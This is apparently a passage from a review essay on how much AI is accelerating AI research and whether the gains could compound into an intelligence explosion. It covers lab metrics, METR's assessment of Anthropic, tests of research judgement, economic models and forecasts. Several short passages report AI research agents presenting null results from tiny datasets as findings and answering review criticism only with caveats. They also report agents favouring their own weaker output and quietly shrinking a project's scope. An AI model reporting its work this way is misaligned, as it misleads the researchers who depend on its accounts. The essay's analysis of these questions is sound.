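People set the research question, and A-Evolve-Training automated the design, coding, running and much of the judging of experiments. The 30-billion-weight model did not replace any of the agents that trained it, so the experiment doesn't test whether a better model would have run the next round better.

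### Code and completed tasks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80%. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the essay describes execution as far advanced and choosing research directions as the remaining bottleneck.

The share of code doesn't measure how much research Claude does. The share would reach 80% if Claude wrote four lines for every line a person wrote, even if people would never have written those four themselves. The essay also reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, argues that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old.

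A simple model of such an estimate treats research output as $\text{code}^{s} \times \text{other work}^{1-s}$, where $s$ is the importance of code. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^s$, which is about 2.8 if $s$ is one half and 2 if it is one third. Kwa acknowledges that the new code may not be equivalent to the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

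Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but relied on other evidence about what the model could do.

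OpenAI has published more detailed figures. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown. In another sign of the change, researchers posted fewer questions to an internal help channel, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

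Running time is a weak indicator of whether the work succeeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a follow-up with the same title, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks to AI agents, spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures. At a 23% success rate, the agents save $0.23 \times 30 = 6.9$ hours of work, but checking takes 5 hours, so the net saving is 1.9 hours. At 46%, the net saving is 8.8 hours. If checking each result takes two hours, delegation loses time at either rate.

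Agents' success rates also vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The work is also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher's use rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

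These success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the rate, or hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers it. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

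OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still need human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would have to work without intervention if it is meant to choose and complete projects alone.

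Companies have also given examples of one model helping to train another. In July OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety and capability report on the models, doesn't mention this contribution.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only close outside study of whether this activity makes models improve faster. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment,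 although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The analysis compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Rate of improvement, where 1 is the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
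| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in the latest year as they would previously have gained in nearly two. The interval beside it understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. The figure for all developers is lower, perhaps because the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

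METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate has doubled, that means it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews suggest how AI could speed up research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. Even if it is right, research as a whole may speed up by less, because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

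nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Both accelerations could therefore come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which may simply have reached Anthropic later.

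This agrees with METR's view of late 2025 but leaves less for AI assistance to explain by October 2026. Benchmark scores alone can't show which cause is responsible, because either would produce a steeper line. A further acceleration as the assistants improve would favour METR's explanation, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

The shape of the increase is uncertain too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by improvement at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, partly because newer unreleased models continued the faster trend.

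The evidence that might show which of these explanations is right is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the material because it could help other developers go faster. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret it.

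Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Whether AI speeds up research by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two can affect policy. Brinsa notes that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have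 crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks have become too easy to separate the best models well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the same problem in METR's tests of public models. The assessment also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

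### Tests of research judgement

Whether AI could make those contributions depends partly on its judgement in choosing questions and experiments and interpreting the results. The most favourable evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Opus 5.5 to make the same progress.

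That is a demanding comparison, because the best of several human attempts is likely to reflect both skill and luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Kirgis and colleagues got a much less favourable result on whole research projects. They obtained two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the central question of each. One concerned personas in language models and the other TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors graded it.

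Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented their failure to detect an effect as a finding. A study with 20 examples, for instance, can easily miss an effect that would be obvious with 2,000.

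The agents were also poor at changing their approach. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no fundamental changes after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and none of their dozens of reviews recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours and more than half of their model budget left. Both papers broke the conference's formatting rules.

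The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, produced nearly all the same faults, so they were not limited to one model or scaffold.

Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because acceptance at a conference is weak evidence. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of being accepted, the probability that at least one of ten gets in is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

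The models' ages may explain part of the conflict with TasteVal, since Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5 and a few months matter if efficiency doubles every three months. But Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found similar weaknesses in newer models. It gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

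Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor. But on research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in an agent that had to decide whether its research was finished.

The differences between the tasks explain more of the conflict:

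| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do | How researchers judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A set task and an agent to run experiments | Choose experiments and draw conclusions | Computing used, compared with experts |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A question and six days | Produce a complete, original paper | Review by people who studied the question |
| Epoch AI | A task from the organisation's own work | Deliver work that staff could use | Hand grading against a standard for employees |

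TasteVal tests only how well a model chooses experiments, so a model can do well without writing a convincing paper or noticing over several days that a project has gone wrong. The other two tests also require those skills. The results are compatible because a model could choose each experiment efficiently and still abandon a good question too early. A lab could already benefit from a model that chooses experiments well if its own researchers supplied the other skills.

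Agents have the same difficulty outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on writing follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions that the scientists themselves had proposed. The agents checked their work too leniently, rarely backtracked and quietly reduced the scope of their projects. Letting them run for longer didn't reliably improve their work.

In all of these tests, people give the AI at least a research direction. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. No human decisions were available to check those ratings against. In trial runs, the kind of research the agent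 did also changed with the one or two sentences, written by a person, that set its research area.

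## Whether improvements compound

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion, because improvements compound only if each one makes the next arrive sooner. If AI doubles the speed of research once and then gives no further boost, progress continues at twice the old rate.

### Good's argument in four premises

In 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The conclusion depends on four premises, and Good left the last two unstated:

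1. Designing AI is a task that AI can do.
2. A better AI does it better.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast as the easy improvements run out.
4. Nothing else, such as computing power, becomes the limit.

One objection to the first premise is that research includes work that agents still do badly, such as recognising that an approach has failed, and running more copies of them may not help. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model of research treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Under that model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But progress can still accelerate with people doing the tasks AI can't, if their share of the work shrinks fast enough.

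The second premise fails if models improve at other things but not at research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Much of AI research is programming and measurement, where training works best, so the narrow capabilities may well keep growing. They cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview's research decisions beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. If the premise holds for this reason, however, the acceleration might stay within the narrow capabilities.

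The third premise is questionable because researchers can find each idea only once. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of data. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI research could differ because its product also does research. Whether improvements compound then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining ideas.

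As for the fourth premise, a lab with a thousand new ideas still needs chips, data and electricity to test them. A better researcher can partly make up for a shortage of these by choosing more informative experiments. Better AI also earns money that can buy more chips, but factories and power stations take years to build, so that loop would be slower than the one Good had in mind.

### A model with one number

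A simple model shows how much depends on the third premise. Let software capability be the amount of useful work a lab gets from a fixed set of chips, and let $r$ be the number of times this capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Assume that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month is proportional to its capability.

To double capability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last, but the AI now works twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

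$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next five take:

| Doubling | $r = 2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 12 | 384 |
| Total | about 36 months | 72 months | 756 months |

At $r = 0.5$, six doublings take 63 years. At $r = 2$, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, so something outside the model has to break the pattern first.

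One possible limit on this acceleration is the time it takes to train a new model. If each doubling requires at least three months of training, the $r = 2$ case speeds up until the fifth doubling and then settles into a steady pace of one every three months, which is still extremely fast but no longer an explosion.

The model also leaves out human researchers, growth in the supply of chips, and the need for chips to run experiments. Adding staff and chips can keep progress going even when $r$ is low. At $r = 0.5$, if these additions double cumulative effort every year, capability keeps doubling every two years.

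The value of $r$ is also unlikely to stay constant. A routine that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. And doubling software capability may not double the system's usefulness to people outside the lab.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli describes AI's contribution to research with two quantities instead of assuming that AI does all of it. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires fast progress in both.

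If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become the limit. With Tadepalli's value for how well tasks can replace each other, a lab whose AI can do a share $\alpha$ of tasks can never produce more than

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/0.39}$$

times as much research as its human staff would alone, even with unlimited computing power. That is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, which limits output in a different way.

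Each quantity has its own return, which serves as $r$ and has to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency from published studies of how quickly algorithms improve. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

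Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and the interval around its estimate covers very different timescales. In the one-number model, six doublings take about 64 months at $r = 1.07$, 32 months at 2.52 and 120 years at 0.45.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the uncertainty in every input, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. His model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and omits the computing power for experiments and for training new models. Either of these could stop the process, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion in reality. The model is more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important input to measure. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of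 the fifth with the fastest.

### What a fixed model can gain

Some researchers think mathematics sets firmer limits. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* considers an agent that keeps revising its work, and may rewrite its scaffold, while the weights of its model stay fixed. It starts from a quality score $V$ that can't exceed 1. If round $t$ raises the score by $\eta_t$, then all the gains together satisfy

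$$\sum_t \eta_t \le 1 - V_0$$

where $V_0$ is the starting score. An agent that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4 in total, however long it runs, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

The paper then assumes that the weights $W$ set a ceiling $V^*(W)$ that no scaffold can exceed. A better tool can move the agent closer to this ceiling, but only new weights or a new architecture can raise it. The proof-checking language Lean has verified the algebra but can't verify the assumed ceiling, on which the conclusion depends.

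Nobody has measured such a ceiling, so it may be far above current agents' performance, and progress could speed up for a long time before it slows. A bounded score can also make large practical gains look small. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it raises the chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. The result also doesn't apply to a lab that uses its agents to train the next model.

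Adding more agents doesn't by itself raise the ceiling either. Choosing the best of several agents' answers reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner but can't exceed it. A majority vote can exceed it, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In a test with 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed each of 23 tasks out of 55. Salvaggio likewise doubts that many copies of one model have the variety a self-improving system needs.

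The practical evidence is weaker than the algebra. In 401 software development sessions with AI agents, the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next. But human programmers showed the same pattern before they had AI tools, so the fixed model may not be the cause. The paper proposes a direct test, holding the model fixed and adding features to the scaffold one at a time, but nobody has run it.

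### Closed training and computational class

In 2026 Hector Zenil argued for a second limit, that a model training on its own output must degenerate as the share of outside data falls towards zero. Rare material disappears, as in model collapse, and small errors build up because nothing corrects them. If each generation adds a random error of typical size 1, the total after 100 generations is typically about 10.

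Zenil assumes that the outside signal vanishes. But Absolute Zero gets its answers from Python, and a lab's agents get theirs from experiments. So the argument doesn't rule out lasting improvement in systems like these, even if people supply no more text.

A third argument is that no program can raise its computational class by revising itself. A computational class is the set of problems that a kind of machine can solve with unlimited time and memory. Any series of rewrites that runs on a computer is itself a computation, so a fixed program could simulate each version in turn and get the same answers. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and this limit also applies to programs that rewrite themselves.

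This assumes that nothing enters the system from outside, and it ignores speed, which is most of what matters in practice. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method in the same computational class takes about 20 million. Human researchers presumably can't leave their computational class either, and they have improved AI a great deal.

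Self-reference is not an obstacle in itself. In the 1940s John von Neumann argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build ones at least as complex as themselves. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may face a similar threshold for improving themselves, although nobody knows how to measure it. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, but a lab can still test the particular changes it cares about.

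### Can research labour replace computing power?

The limits in economic models are less absolute but closer to what labs face. In an explosion driven by software alone, AI supplies more and more research labour while the supply of chips stays fixed. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, scarce computing power caps output.

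Suppose the two inputs matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the computing power for experiments stays the same. In the standard formula, research output grows as follows:

| $\sigma$ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that suggests the two inputs can replace each other. Their first model fits the equation

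$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research computing power, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $p$ the price of computing. It gave $\sigma = 2.58$. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to computing prices goes with about 28% more computing power per employee.

Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Some ideas may need testing on an AI model nearly as large as the best current ones, which have grown enormously. The price of such an experiment therefore rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers could not replace the experiments. The estimate from this model was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of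 zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what research needs. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a constant number of human researchers would set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

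Neither estimate is firm. Both rest on only 27 yearly observations, and no company publishes how much computing power it uses for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over the years.

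The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from above the crucial value of 1 to 0.89.

AI could also loosen the limit in the second model by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, a lab can run 1,000 of them in place of one large one. A one-off gain of this kind would speed up research, but it would change the conditions for an explosion only if AI kept getting better at such predictions.

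### A threshold of 15% per point

The 2026 follow-up by Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, avoids having to choose between the two models. It asks how strongly one improvement in AI currently feeds into the next. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much capability increases when algorithms improve.

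They take both growth rates as a tripling every year, so the first factor is 1. The third is about 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing power. The second factor therefore has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

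To estimate the actual figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when coding agents did not clearly make engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out as

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point, too little for self-sustaining acceleration. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 15% per point would have multiplied productivity by more than nine over the same 16 points.

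This conclusion is sensitive to the first factor. If algorithms improve tenfold per year, the highest published estimate, the first factor is $\ln 10 / \ln 3 \approx 2.1$ and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Like Tadepalli's calculation, this one can't be settled without better data on how fast algorithms are improving.

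The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. In a short note with the same title as the paper, two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

Another assumption works in the opposite direction. The calculation treats better algorithms and more training computing power as interchangeable, but Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that algorithmic progress has mainly helped very large models. In an extreme version, capability depends on algorithms $A$ and training computing power $T$ as follows:

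$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T$ stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until $A$ reaches 100, and capability then stays at 10,000. An automated lab could keep inventing better algorithms after that, but they would bring no further benefit until it had more chips.

### What Cotra infers from METR's estimate

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before has changed this debate more than any economic model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be speeding up researchers if that estimate is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The reasoning has three steps:

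1. Capability comes from better algorithms and from more training computing power. If both contributed equally before and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
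3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts it at perhaps 10 times today.

Cotra then argues that better models will speed up researchers further. If this acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year under what she calls the "naive extrapolation."

The second step assumes that $\sigma$ is 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. With the same equal starting weights, tripling progress would take only about 6 times as much labour if $\sigma$ were 2.58, but no amount of extra labour would be enough if $\sigma$ were 0.5. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, a very tight limit from computing power is less likely, at least so far, unless AI has made each experiment more informative.

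However, a doubling of speed shows only that AI helps, not that its help will keep growing fast enough to support the extrapolation. A lab with $r$ below 1 could also speed up when it first adopts good coding agents and then level off. A pace that keeps rising without faster growth in staff or chips would be evidence of compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

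### Forecasts before and after the estimate

Forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 8%. In February 2026, Kwa described in METR's *Notes* a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

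After METR's November estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At this milestone, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon.

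These forecasts are less independent than they look, since they were all made in response to the same estimate of one company's progress. Some researchers, such as Ege Erdil, are more cautious. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

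### Human and organisational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. A hospital that gets a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet.

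This contradicts Cotra's extrapolation less than it may seem to, because the extrapolation concerns how capable models become inside a lab, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly discuss what happens outside it. A lab could have a superhuman researcher in 2027 while most organisations still work much as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

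The two views do conflict if progress inside the lab depends on the world outside. If an explosion needs only software, slow adoption does little to delay it. But if each new generation also needs many more chips, someone has to pay for them and allow the data centres to be built. Developers cancelled at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Slow adoption would also leave AI companies with less revenue to spend on chips, although they still get much of their money from investors, whose willingness to invest depends on what they expect AI to become.
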